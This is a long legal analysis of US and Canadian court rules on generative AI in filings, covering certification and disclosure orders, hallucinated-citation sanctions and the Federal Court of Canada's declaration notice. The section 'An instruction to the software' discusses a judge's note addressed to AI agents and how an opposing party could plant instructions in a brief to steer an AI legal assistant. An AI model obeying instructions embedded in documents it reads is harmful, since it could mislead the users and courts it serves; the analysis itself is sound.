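The Western District of North Carolina's order of June 18, 2024 is nearly the opposite of Missouri's ban, which covered drafting but not research. According to Ropes & Gray, the North Carolina order prohibits AI in research for court filings and does not separately mention drafting. The judges exempted AI "embedded in the standard on-line legal research sources" and named four: Westlaw, Lexis, Fastcase and Bloomberg. The filer must also certify that someone has checked every statement and citation. *North Carolina's Western District Issues AI Standing Order* (Boysen, 2024) reports that lawyers must file the certificate with every brief.

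The order is both too strict and too loose. It covers all AI, generative or not, and Ropes & Gray reads the exemption as limited to the four named services. On a literal reading, a lawyer who finds a decision through an ordinary web search breaks the rule, because AI helps rank the results. Yet the word "embedded" exempts any AI the four companies add to their products, so a new chatbot would be exempt even if no judge had considered whether it was reliable.

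Two decisions show what the judges cared about when they enforced the order. In *Mayar v. Department of State* (August 2025), self-represented plaintiffs had used AI to translate parts of a motion into English and had not filed the certificate. Judge Kenneth Bell refused the government's request to strike the motion. The plaintiffs had quickly certified that they used the tool only for translation, and Bell explained that the certificate existed to protect the court from false citations, not to serve as a "sword" against otherwise valid papers. His reading was sensible, but no one could have been sure of it from the order alone.

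In the second decision, *Smith v. Polk Co.* (August 2026), a lawyer had filed no certificate and her papers contained fabricated quotations. *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) quotes her explanation to the court. She said that she did not use AI for legal research, and that she ran her briefs through a LexisNexis program that analyses them, then corrected any error that looked "alarming". She also had another AI program "embedded in her practice", which she said could not hallucinate. The court found this inadequate because the order required a lawyer, or a paralegal working under one, to verify the citations, and she had left that to software. She also hadn't named the other program or offered any evidence that it couldn't hallucinate. The court imposed no penalty because she had accepted responsibility, but it warned her that similar errors would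 bring sanctions.

Under the North Carolina order, a lawyer may therefore find cases with the AI inside Lexis but may not rely on Lexis to check them. The order's second requirement, to check the cases, has held up better than the first because it applies to a fabricated quotation from any source, and a judge can test compliance by looking up the quotation. The judge in *Smith* never had to decide whether the unnamed program fell within the exemption.

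### Who can use the exempt tools

Exemptions for Westlaw and Lexis favour people who can pay for those services. The *AI Court Rules Tracker*, run by Elizabeth Guo of Harvard Law School, warns that treating the two services differently from other AI "may disadvantage less well-resourced litigants". Lawyers at small firms can also lack access to them, as Schwartz did in *Mata*.

Greenberg's revision makes the disadvantage worse. Newman's exemption includes Google and Bing, so a litigant without a subscription can at least use a free search engine and its summaries. Under Greenberg's revision, a lawyer may use information from Westlaw, which may include a generated summary, but a litigant may not use the free summary on Google.

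A judge could reasonably trust Westlaw or Lexis more than a general chatbot or an AI Overview for reasons unrelated to price. Westlaw and Lexis hold collections of real court decisions. When either service generates an answer, it can first retrieve relevant decisions and supply them to a language model, which writes from those texts and links to them. A general chatbot working from its training data alone does not have those texts. An AI Overview draws on web pages, whose quality varies much more than that of a law publisher's database.

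This reply supports an exemption for tools that draw on real decisions, but not a list of brands. Free collections such as CourtListener also hold real decisions, and a tool that retrieved cases from one of them would have the same advantage. Even with retrieval, the search can miss the controlling decision, and the model can misstate a decision it found. In both cases the citation is real but the description of the law is wrong, so a reader who checks only that the case exists will miss the error.

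*Barteca Holdings v. Tacobarn Newtown*, a Connecticut case that Berman also describes, shows how little an automated check may cover. A lawyer wrote a brief himself and then took suggestions from ChatGPT, Claude and a paid tool called Open Law. Worried about hallucinations, he ran every case through Shepard's, the Lexis service that traces how later courts have treated a decision. Shepard's confirmed that the cases existed, but he still had to read them. He did not adequately check the page references or the quotations, some of which did not exist. In August 2026 the court fined him $3,500 and referred him to a disciplinary committee.

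A general order issued by the federal court in Hawaii in November 2023 requires a declaration from anyone who files material generated by AI or bought from commercial brief writers. No declaration is necessary if every source can be found on well-accepted research tools such as Westlaw, Lexis or Bloomberg. The order names these products as places to confirm a source, but doesn't ban other tools for finding it. A litigant who learns of a case from a free chatbot can therefore qualify for the exception, provided the case is real. People without a subscription may still struggle to confirm this, so some unfairness remains.

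### A ban during hearings

In November 2026 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of the Southern District of Illinois limited a ban by time instead of by product. Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (2026) reports that she held a hearing on November 12 in *Huffman v. U.S. Steel Corp.*, an employment case. After her questions, the plaintiff's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, paused to type on his phone, sometimes for 20 to 30 seconds, and read out what appeared. *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes her account, in which Applewhite first said he was "just writing notes" into a system that "pulls up my record for me", then readily admitted using AI when she asked. She told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using it.

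Rosenstengel did not sanction Applewhite. Instead, her November 30 opinion announced a rule that she had thought "went without saying": lawyers and self-represented litigants may under no circumstances use AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial". Radar Digital reports that they may still use AI to prepare documents but remain responsible for them. Applewhite told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*).

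A lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot can look up each case before signing, but one who reads an answer aloud seconds after generating it has no time to check it. Rosenstengel saw no sign that Applewhite had paused to assess whether the output was accurate or served his client. Existing rules also cover oral argument less fully than briefs. Rule 11 applies to signed papers and later arguments in support of them, but not to a new argument that a lawyer makes on the spot. Rosenstengel didn't need a new rule to deal with Applewhite, because he had ignored a direct instruction, but other lawyers now have notice.

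Her rule is also easier to enforce than a ban on AI in drafting, because she could see the phone and hear the pauses, whereas Newman can't watch a lawyer write. Her rule won't go out of date when Google changes its results page, because it doesn't depend on any product's name.

The rule's wording still leaves some cases unclear. Rosenstengel wrote that Applewhite was not using AI "merely to expedite his search through the record", which suggests that a simple search would have troubled her less, but the rule has no exception for one. A lawyer who uses AI-assisted software to find a page of testimony while a witness is speaking appears to break it. The phrase "during trial" is also ambiguous, since a trial can last for weeks and lawyers write motions in the evenings. Read literally, it would forbid them from drafting with AI at night, although they could have done so the week before the trial.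 Self-represented litigants who need live translation, as the *Mayar* plaintiffs might have, would need permission that the rule does not mention.

### An instruction to the software

Rosenstengel also addressed AI agents directly, in note 11 on the last of the opinion's 34 pages. Eugene Volokh reproduced the note in Reason under a headline about its instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order". In Radar Digital's paraphrase, she asks any agent that recognises that a user wants legal analysis during a hearing or trial to warn the user that courts generally frown on the practice. She also asks it to advise the user to consult the local rules, the rules of professional conduct and the judge in the case.

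The other rules in this field bind the person who uses a tool. If it worked, this note would take effect before the person broke a rule, and would reach litigants who had never read the judge's requirements. Because it calls for a warning rather than a refusal, mistakenly warning a law student or a reporter would do little harm.

Volokh doubts that the note will affect any AI program, and there are good reasons to agree. A model would have to encounter the opinion in its training data, in search results or in a user's upload, and then follow the note. Developers try to make their systems ignore commands hidden in documents, because an attacker can plant them there. If an AI legal assistant followed any instruction it found in a court file, an opposing party could put one in a brief. The system would also have to detect that its user was in a courtroom, but a question typed during oral argument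 may look the same as one typed at a desk.

The note has no legal force over the companies that make chatbots, which were not parties to the case. The enforceable part of Rosenstengel's opinion is the rule for the people in her courtroom. A developer could still adopt the note's warning voluntarily, which would be more dependable than relying on a model to read it on page 34.

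## Court-wide certification rules in US federal courts

Most of the orders described so far apply in one judge's courtroom, so a lawyer with cases before several judges may have to file a different statement with each. Some federal courts have tried to replace these orders with a single rule. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate in November 2023 and dropped it seven months later. The Northern District of Texas, which includes Dallas, adopted a disclosure rule in June 2024. The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court in Denver, adopted a certification rule on November 20, 2026. Judge Wang's order in Colorado, which is not court-wide, requires everyone to file a certificate, including people who used no AI.

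### The Fifth Circuit's proposal

Briefs in federal appeals already carry a certificate of compliance stating the word count and typeface. The Fifth Circuit's *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5th Cir. R. 32.3* would have required lawyers and self-represented litigants to also certify in this certificate that they had used no generative AI program in drafting the document, or that a human had reviewed all generated text for accuracy and approved it. The court could strike the document and sanction the signer for a material misrepresentation.

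Starr's template joined the same two promises with "or", so lawyers could sign it without saying which one applied. The Fifth Circuit's draft form listed them as separate options, so the judges and the other side would have seen whether a brief's author had used AI. The form did not define generative AI and, like Vaden's order, covered drafting but not research.

The Fifth Circuit's (2024) list of comments on its draft rule has 17 entries. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) reports that more than a dozen lawyers raised concerns. Some wanted a stricter rule. Gary Sasso, president of the law firm Carlton Fields, which did not allow generative AI in its legal work, called the draft "almost worse than no policy at all" in an email the firm submitted. He imagined a lawyer who asks ChatGPT for a whole brief, then has a first-year associate confirm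 that the cases exist and say what the brief claims. Nobody would have looked for adverse decisions that the brief left out, or for a better legal theory. Sasso's premise that generative AI cannot think has aged badly, but his point about omissions doesn't depend on it, because checking a brief's citations won't reveal a missing one.

Other commenters objected to particular words. Alan Goldstein, a California lawyer, pointed out that "a human" could be anybody, and wanted the text reviewed by a lawyer admitted to the court or someone under that lawyer's direct supervision. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of San Antonio, writing for himself and Maura Grossman, who co-wrote the 2023 critique, proposed removing AI from the rule and having every filer certify that "all citations and legal analysis has been reviewed for accuracy". This would also cover a lawyer who copies an old brief from the internet,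 which Brian King of New Orleans cited as an existing problem that needed no special rule. But their wording doesn't specify who must do the reviewing, so the lawyer in *Smith v. Polk Co.*, who relied on software to check her citations, could have argued that she complied.

The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm that often appears before the Fifth Circuit, objected in more detail. Its *Comment in Response to Notice of Proposed Amendment* (2024) compares two lawyers. One tells ChatGPT to draft a motion to dismiss, while the other writes the motion and asks ChatGPT to make one section clearer. Both would have to choose the same option on the form. The second lawyer might fear being mistaken for the first and either stop using the tool or falsely deny using it. The firm observed that such editing is essentially impossible to detect.

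The firm's next example involved Westlaw, which had just added a feature that answers legal questions in generated prose. One lawyer might paste an answer into a research memo, and a colleague might copy it into a brief without knowing where it came from. The colleague would then certify in good faith, but wrongly, that nobody had used AI. The firm also asked about BriefCatch, an editing program for Microsoft Word whose maker was planning to add AI. It asked whether a lawyer would have to report the program's change from "notwithstanding the fact that" to "even though". As with Baylson's order, some lawyers would report everything to be safe, and the court would learn little.

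The firm preferred no new rule, but it offered a shorter certificate in which the signer promises that a human checked any text produced by generative AI. Like Starr's wording, this would require checking without revealing whether the signer had used AI.

The firm also argued that existing rules were enough, but this objection is weaker on appeal, where Rule 11 does not apply. The appellate rules the firm cited let a court discipline lawyers and award damages for frivolous appeals, but they don't list what a lawyer promises by signing a brief. In The Texas Lawbook, the Dallas lawyer David Coale and a co-author worried that the certificate could lead to satellite litigation, meaning disputes about the certificate instead of the case. Another Texas Lawbook article warned that verifying every output might eventually become unreasonable. This may prove true of legal analysis, but checking whether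 a case exists takes little time however good the tools become.

Comments on the Fifth Circuit's proposed certification rule were largely negative, according to a Reuters report relayed in eDiscovery Today's *No Generative AI Certification Rule for 5th Circuit* (2024). The court announced on June 12, 2024 that it would not adopt the rule, according to King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024). The Fifth Circuit's *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* tells lawyers that they must already check their filings carefully and that "I used AI" will not excuse sanctionable conduct. The announcement cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B), which concerns bankruptcy appeals, but the court probably meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on conduct unbecoming a member of its bar.

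### The Northern District of Texas's disclosure rule

Two days earlier, the Northern District of Texas, a trial court within the Fifth Circuit, had decided to require disclosure of AI use. *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024) adopted Local Civil Rule 7.2(f) after public comment, along with a matching rule for criminal cases, both effective September 3, 2024. A Dallas lawyer must therefore disclose AI use in a brief to the federal trial court but not in an appeal to the Fifth Circuit.

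The rule's definition has four elements:

| Wording | What it achieves | Where it is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A "computer tool", whatever its name | Covers new products without listing brands | A "tool" could be one feature or the whole program |
| "capable of generating new content" | Leaves out software that only finds existing documents | The test is what the tool can do, not what the lawyer did with it |
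| "in response to a submitted prompt (such as a query)" | Leaves out simple spelling correction, which needs no request | A typed search is also a query |
| "by learning from a large reference database of examples" | Leaves out templates and form-filling software | A model does this learning in training, before anyone submits a prompt |

The word "capable" causes the most trouble. Westlaw can now write answers, so a lawyer who uses it only to retrieve a known decision has used a tool capable of generating new content. Microsoft Word with Copilot is also capable of this, so the rule, read literally, would cover a brief typed by hand in Word. A judge would probably avoid this result by treating the search box and the AI assistant as separate tools, but the rule doesn't include that distinction. The court could have avoided the problem by asking whether the lawyer had used content that a tool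 generated. Justice Hanlon's definition in New York also depends on what the technology can do.

The disclosure duty in subsection (f)(1) applies to a "brief". Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) reported that a judge held in December 2024 that the duty therefore did not cover a self-represented plaintiff's amended complaint. The duty arises when someone has "prepared" the brief using generative AI. "Prepared" is broader than "drafted" and plausibly includes research. The rule sets no minimum amount of AI use, so using AI to polish one sentence seems to count.

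The disclosure must appear on the first page, under its own heading. The lawyer need not name the tool, and must identify the AI-assisted passages only if the judge asks. But the rule doesn't require lawyers to keep track of those passages, so some may not be able to answer. It also doesn't require anyone to check the output, leaving that duty to Rule 11.

Under subsection (f)(3), a party who files a brief without the disclosure "certifies that no part of the brief was prepared using generative artificial intelligence". People who use no AI have nothing to write, and an AI user who omits the disclosure makes a false statement. The court thus gets a certificate with every brief and almost no extra paperwork. But a self-represented litigant who has never read the rule also makes this certification, and so does the lawyer in the Institute for Justice's example who copies from a colleague's memo.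 Read literally, the rule makes the client certify even when only the lawyer knows which software the firm used.

In October 2025, Judge Ed Kinkeade applied the rule in *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025). The plaintiff's lawyer had used generative AI to prepare a response to a summary judgment motion, which asks the judge to decide a case without a trial, and had not disclosed it. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) identifies the lawyer as Javier Perez and reports that Kinkeade found violations of both the local rule and Rule 11, though not over fake case citations. The disclosure rule therefore gave the judge a ground for sanctions that did not require an invented case. The dispute also confirms part of the prediction about satellite litigation, because Kinkeade had to rule on both the AI issue and the defendant's motion to strike.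 In that motion, the defendant complained that the plaintiff's false AI analysis would give her a "windfall" of extra argument.

Michelle Yeary, a lawyer who surveyed AI orders for the Drug and Device Law blog in 2026, sees such disputes as an opportunity and advises lawyers to read their opponents' certifications carefully for material to challenge a filing and prepare a Rule 11 motion. These challenges help judges enforce the rules when the certification conceals a real error, but waste their time when the brief is accurate and the certification has a minor defect.

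The local rule has not made practice uniform even within its own district. Judge Kacsmaryk kept Starr's certificate, so lawyers before him must file it as well as include the disclosure on each brief. The Southern District of Texas' *General Order 2025-04* (2025) cautions filers to check AI-drafted papers for accuracy and refers them to Rule 11. The Eastern District revised its AI rule, effective December 1, 2025, after seeing more filings containing unverified AI output, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. National rules are unlikely to settle these differences soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the federal judiciary is close to shelving its own AI project, partly because officials can't agree on how to define AI.

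### A certificate on every filing in Judge Wang's court

Wang's (2025) *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires a certificate about "the use, or non-use," of generative AI in every filing from December 1, 2025, but only in her cases. According to Rev's *Colorado AI Rules for Lawyers*, the District of Colorado has no district-wide rule, and Magistrate Judge Susan Prose has a narrower order.

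Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign the certificate. If they used generative AI in drafting, each must certify that the filer or another human personally reviewed the AI's language for accuracy, even if someone later edited it, and that every legal citation refers to a real authority. If the certificate is missing, Wang may strike the filing without considering its substance, but the filer may then submit a corrected version. This penalty is mild for a lawyer with time to spare but could be serious for someone who files on the last day before a deadline.

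Wang's sample certificates don't quite match the order. The order covers AI used "in preparing the filing", but the sample for people who used none states only that they did not use it "to draft this filing". A lawyer who used a chatbot for research but wrote every sentence could truthfully sign that sample without disclosing a use the order seems to cover. The sample for AI users names ChatGPT and states that the client was told of its use and agreed to it. The order requires neither statement, and Wang describes the samples as illustrative, but lawyers tend to copy a court's model wording.

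Every filer must certify whether they used AI, but those who report no AI use have no duty under the rule to check the citations and certify nothing about them. Rodriguez and Grossman's certificate would instead have required every filer to vouch for the citations and none to mention AI.

The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* objected to this order on free speech, due process and equal protection grounds, and argued that it encroached on work product. Wang upheld the order on April 17, 2026. In the passage of the decision that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, Wang calls all the plaintiff's arguments "without merit" and gives no further reasons.

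Volokh gives reasons to doubt the free speech objection. Courts routinely compel statements in briefs, such as word counts and disclosures of who funded an outside party's brief, and this usually raises no First Amendment question. He allows that a rule requiring a particular viewpoint, such as one that made lawyers include the Pledge of Allegiance, might be different. His argument is convincing on speech but doesn't address the work-product objection, which is as weak against Wang's bare statement of AI use as it was against Baylson's. The sample certificate's sentence on client consent comes closer to private matters because it reports a conversation between lawyer and client. *Hessert* provides a result on that point but no reasoning.

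### The Tenth Circuit's rule

The Tenth Circuit, which hears appeals from Colorado and five neighbouring states, had dealt with several AI-related filings by 2026. In December 2025 it affirmed the dismissal of Rashonna Moore's employment discrimination claims and, as an alternative ground, dismissed her appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI (Tenth Circuit, 2025). Moore had no lawyer, and her brief contained 11 citations that matched no known decision and two to real cases that did not support her claims, according to Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice*. The court ordered her to state under penalty of perjury in any future filing whether she had used AI.

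In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit fined a lawyer, Kusmin Amarsingh, $1,000 after she admitted using AI to draft a brief that cited nonexistent cases. It also sent its order to the disciplinary authorities in Maryland, where she was licensed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). In March the court warned another litigant, Biglow, about apparent misuse of AI in a reply brief and several motions (Tenth Circuit, 2026).

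The Tenth Circuit proposed its rule in September. The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, explained that lawyers already had to check their filings, but the court kept receiving AI-generated material that nobody had checked, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. The proposal drew few comments, and the judges approved the rule on November 20, according to *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the Tenth Circuit is the first of the 13 federal appeals courts to adopt one of this kind.

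Lawyers and self-represented litigants will have to certify that a human checked the filing before submission, but the rule does not ban AI. As РАПСИ describes the rule, that person must confirm that every cited authority exists, that the quotations and references are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments built on them. The last check goes further than Wang's order, which covers only whether the cited authorities are real, and it would catch a real case that a chatbot had misdescribed. Filers must also have no improper purpose, such as delay, and must support their factual claims from the record. These duties closely resemble those in Rule 11, and the appellate rules had lacked such a list.

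The court may act on its own initiative or at a party's request, and may penalise the signing lawyer, the client or both. It can:

- disregard the affected argument or strike the document
- dismiss the appeal or affirm the decision under appeal
- impose a fine
- order the offender to pay the other side's resulting costs, including lawyers' fees
- begin disciplinary proceedings, which can end in a reprimand, suspension or loss of the right to practise in that court

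Disregarding one argument is a proportionate response to a fake citation, because the rest of the appeal survives. Dismissal is much harsher, and the client loses the appeal even if only the lawyer was careless. Under Rule 11, courts cannot fine a represented client for unsupported legal arguments. РАПСИ mentions no similar protection in the Tenth Circuit's rule.

Press accounts conflict on whether the rule covers every filing or only those prepared with AI. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) first describes it as covering filings "that use artificial intelligence", then says that lawyers and self-represented litigants must certify that a human verified all cited authorities and quotations. InternetUA described the September proposal as applying to documents prepared with AI. РАПСИ begins with AI-assisted documents but then lists the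 duties without that condition. The clauses on delay and factual support suggest that the rule covers every filing, since neither problem is specific to AI, but this isn't conclusive.

If a certification rule covers every filing, lawyers can attach the certificate routinely. If only AI use triggers the rule, attaching the certificate implies that the lawyer used AI, so a cautious lawyer who attaches it without having used AI could give a false impression.

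### Certificates from everyone or only from AI users

The table compares the rules and the alternatives that commenters proposed to the Fifth Circuit.

| Rule or proposal | Who makes a statement | Does it reveal AI use? | What someone must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit draft | Every filer | Yes | AI-generated text |
| Institute for Justice version | Every filer | No | AI-generated text, if there is any |
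| Rodriguez and Grossman version | Every filer | No | All citations and legal analysis |
| Northern District of Texas | AI users; silence counts as a denial | Yes | Nothing beyond Rule 11 |
| Wang | Every filer | Yes | AI-drafted language and all citations, if AI helped draft |
| Tenth Circuit | Every filer or only AI users; accounts conflict | Only if AI use is the trigger | All authorities and quotations, and whether the cases support the arguments |

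Requiring a certificate only from filers who use AI creates no work for anyone else, but a missing certificate could mean that the filer used no AI, forgot or lied, and the court can't tell which. The Northern District of Texas treats a missing certificate as a denial of AI use, but proving the denial false still takes other evidence. The requirement also depends on a definition of AI, so it is subject to the problems created by the phrase "capable of generating new content". As AI use spreads, the rule saves less work because most lawyers must file the certificate anyway.

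If every filing must carry a certificate, a clerk can see at once when one is missing. A certificate that concerns only accuracy, as Rodriguez and Grossman proposed, also needs no definition of AI, gives filers no reason to hide their tools and covers mistakes people make without AI. Wang's version makes missing certificates easy to spot but lacks these other advantages. Filers must declare whether they used AI, so they still have to know what counts as AI. Either version adds a statement to every paper, even a short request for more time, and Wang's order adds to the burden by requiring a signature from everyone who helped draft the paper.

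Lawyers may also sign a universal certificate out of habit. An article in the National Law Review argues that AI certificates "change paperwork, not practice", because lawyers sign them after the work is done and nothing forces them to look up the cases first. This objection is stronger for a certificate that lawyers attach to every filing. A signed certificate may still help a judge who later has to show that a lawyer knew about the duty to check.

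Courts can also require statements only from people who have given cause for concern, as the Tenth Circuit did with Moore. The District of Kansas' *Standing Order 26-01* (2026) reserves the power to require sworn statements in any case, which could cover how much a party used AI, which tool it used and for which passages, and whether the filer verified each authority. This approach spares careful filers and gives the judge much more detail, but it applies only after something has gone wrong.

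National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* proposes making filers submit the cases they cite instead of promising that they checked them. The federal courts' electronic filing system would then compare the brief's table of authorities with the uploaded cases. This check would apply equally to every filer and expose any citation without a matching upload before a judge read the brief. It would not have stopped LoDuca, who responded to Castel's order by filing ChatGPT-generated excerpts of the fake cases. To catch those, the system would have to compare each upload with a database of real decisions.

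## The Federal Court of Canada's declaration rule

Few judges who require statements about AI publish how many they receive, but the Federal Court of Canada does. It also defines AI use more carefully than American courts have. The court is a national trial court that mainly reviews federal government decisions, most of them about immigration. Paul Crampton, then its chief justice, issued a notice on AI on December 20, 2023, and revised it on May 7, 2024. Anyone who files a document containing AI-generated content must declare it in the first paragraph. Three or four of the almost 28,000 filings in 2024 included a declaration.

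### From the first notice to the second

The first notice, which the Ontario Bar Association quotes, required parties to inform the court and each other if they had used AI "to create or generate new content in preparing a document". Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024) reproduces the model declaration: "Artificial intelligence (AI) was used to generate content in this document." A judge who read that declaration at the top of a long brief would not know which parts to check.

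The court consulted lawyers first, but Law360 Canada's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure, won't use automated decision-making tools* reports that the Canadian Bar Association wanted a wider and longer consultation. Crampton's office replied that the draft the association had published was out of date, and that the notice reflected two years of work by the court's technology committee. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman saw no convincing reason for a declaration when a human had properly checked the AI's output. The second notice doesn't resolve his objection, because people must still declare content they have checked.

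The revision answered questions from the court's AI working group, according to E-TIPS Newsletter's *Humans Update Federal Court Practice Notice Regarding Use of AI*. It also changed when a declaration is required. The 2023 notice required one if a person had used AI to generate something while preparing the document, but since May 2024 the test has been whether the document includes content that AI created. A lawyer who used AI to generate an outline and then discarded it arguably had to declare that under the first wording but not under the second. The new model declaration also gives paragraph numbers ("20-30" in the example) so readers can find the AI content.

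### The definition and the co-author test

The Federal Court's revised notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), defines AI as a computer system "capable of generating new content" and of independently creating information or documents, usually from prompts. It excludes AI that only follows "pre-set instructions", and lists system automation, voice recognition and document editing as examples. These examples no longer fit well, because modern voice recognition relies on trained models rather than fixed instructions, and document editors now include chatbots. The exclusion makes more sense when such tools only record or tidy a person's own words, as they traditionally have.

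The word "capable" makes the Northern District of Texas's rule too broad, but the Canadian notice adds a second condition, that AI must have created the content. A lawyer who never uses the assistant in Microsoft Word has nothing to declare, but one who lets it write a paragraph must declare that paragraph, even though the text didn't come from an outside website.

The Court requires a declaration when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author". It doesn't require one when AI suggested changes, made recommendations or critiqued something a human had already written, and that human could then consider the changes and make them manually. This exempts most lawyers who ask a chatbot to find weaknesses in a draft. But the rule may treat identical text differently, because a lawyer who retypes a suggested sentence word for word has arguably made the change manually, while one who clicks "accept"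 has let the software insert it.

The rule does not cover certified tribunal records, which are the files that government decision-makers send to the court. It also excludes expert reports, because the court expects experts to disclose AI in the summary of methods that their code of conduct already requires. Unlike most American orders, the notice addresses lawyers who take over a case and may not know how earlier documents were written. The court asks them only to make their best efforts to find out, and to make a declaration if there is reason to believe that AI wrote part of those documents.

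The court confirms that a declaration will not "in and of itself" lead it to draw an adverse inference. The declaration is meant to tell the court and the other side where AI was used. The court urges people to verify AI output but does not ask them to certify that they have, and the signer remains responsible for accuracy under the ordinary rules. Intellectual property lawyers had resisted a requirement that senior counsel sign off, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025), which record a meeting between judges and lawyers.

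The Federal Court applies one rule to everybody because it thought it unfair to put extra AI duties on self-represented litigants while letting lawyers rely on their existing duties as officers of the court. A month earlier, the federal court in eastern Missouri had regulated only self-represented litigants, who don't owe those duties.

### Three borderline uses

In November 2024 the court posted YouTube videos explaining when people must declare. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) describes the English one, in which Justice Alan Diner, chair of the technology committee, works through examples. Some of his answers are hard to derive from the notice.

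Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for the leading cases on a point, reads every one of them in a reliable database, and writes the argument herself. People don't usually consider a research assistant a co-author for supplying a list of cases. Diner still says she must make a declaration, because AI generated the content even though a human verified it. But he also says the rule doesn't cover legal research software, so she wouldn't have to declare anything if she had found the same cases with an ordinary database search. The lawyer who used the chatbot would also struggle to say which paragraphs to list, since the cases may have shaped the whole argument.

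Suppose a lawyer writes a 30-page draft and has a chatbot cut it to 15. The ideas are hers, but the software chose what to leave out and how to word the rest. Diner says that using a grammar checker to simplify content needs no declaration. Halving a document goes well beyond that, and the exemption for suggestions doesn't fit, because the software made the changes itself. In *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025), Crampton discusses almost exactly this example as a way judges might use AI. He says it needs very careful thought because it comes close to the substance of a decision. He was not talking about litigants, but his reasoning suggests that the lawyer should declare. The notice doesn't specify how much rewriting requires a declaration.

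Translation is the hardest of the three. Suppose a litigant writes her argument in Arabic and asks a chatbot to put it into English. The software chose the English words, but every point is hers. Her lawyer might compare this with voice recognition, which the notice excludes even though it also turns a person's words into another form. Diner treats AI translation as co-authorship unless the person drafted and translated the text and used AI only for minor touch-ups. Crampton agreed that translations need a declaration because they may be inaccurate. Requiring one is defensible, since a mistranslated date can defeat a refugee claim. But the declaration would describe every paragraph as AI-generated even though the litigant wrote them all in Arabic. In North Carolina, Judge Bell excused the *Mayar* plaintiffs for omitting a certificate in a similar situation.

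For doubtful cases, Diner suggests asking whether AI is doing something people would previously have done themselves or given to an associate or student. This test is too broad, because it would cover proofreading, which lawyers used to do themselves, yet Diner exempts grammar checkers. In practice the examples settle more cases than the test does, and anyone who reads only the notice will miss them.

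### Three or four declarations

When the court released the videos, Diner said it had received two declarations, one in English and one in French. CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* reports that Crampton said on a podcast that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 legal filings in 2024 declared AI use. That is about one in 7,000. By May 30, 2025, the total had reached four or five "at last check", according to the Canadian Bar Association's minutes. In October, Crampton still described the number as very low.

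The 28,000 are probably new cases, not documents. Immigration filings passed 24,000 in 2024, which matches the 24,000 cases Diner expected, and the court projected about 3,000 other files for 2025. Since one case can produce several briefs and motions, the share of documents with a declaration is probably lower still.

Crampton contrasted the count with what he saw at conferences. When speakers asked who was using AI, more than half the room raised their hands, and the minutes record the same result at a recent meeting of immigration lawyers. A show of hands is a crude measure because it includes people who use AI to write emails or summarise evidence, which the notice doesn't cover, and because conference attendees may not be typical. Most of these accounts also date from 2025, while the count of three or four is for 2024.

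The gap is too wide for full compliance to be plausible. If AI had written some part of a filing in just 1% of the 28,000 cases, the court should have received about 280 declarations. Four declarations would mean that about one in 70 people required to declare AI use did so.

### Why so few

Crampton offered three possible explanations: people weren't using AI to draft their submissions, didn't know about the notice, or were deliberately ignoring it. The first can't explain much. Some immigration lawyers reuse templates and don't need a chatbot, but Diner was sure that AI had been used in more than two of the expected 24,000 cases, and later decisions confirmed undeclared use.

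Much of the non-compliance is probably due to people not knowing about the rule. The English video had about 400 views when Law360 Canada reported on it, three days after its release. Lawyers come to the Federal Court from every province, and many also appear in courts that don't require disclosure. But the court publicised the rule repeatedly, and the total number of declarations rose only from two to four or five in the seven months after the videos appeared. At least one litigant, Munchang Choi, knew about the notice and still filed no declaration.

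Fear of stigma would explain silence among people who did know. Slaw's *The Inevitability of AI in Court* (2025), from a Canadian legal website, describes judges who declined to read self-represented litigants' submissions because AI had generated them. A litigant who has heard of such cases has reason to doubt the court's promise of neutrality, even if the cases came from another court. The promise also covers only the judge, who will not hold a declaration against the filer. Crampton wanted opponents to read the filer's citations "with much greater care", so a lawyer confident in her work would face extra challenges and expense by declaring, and gain nothing. Declarations stayed rare after the court added the promise in May 2024. No one has published a survey asking lawyers why they didn't declare, so the evidence for stigma is circumstantial.

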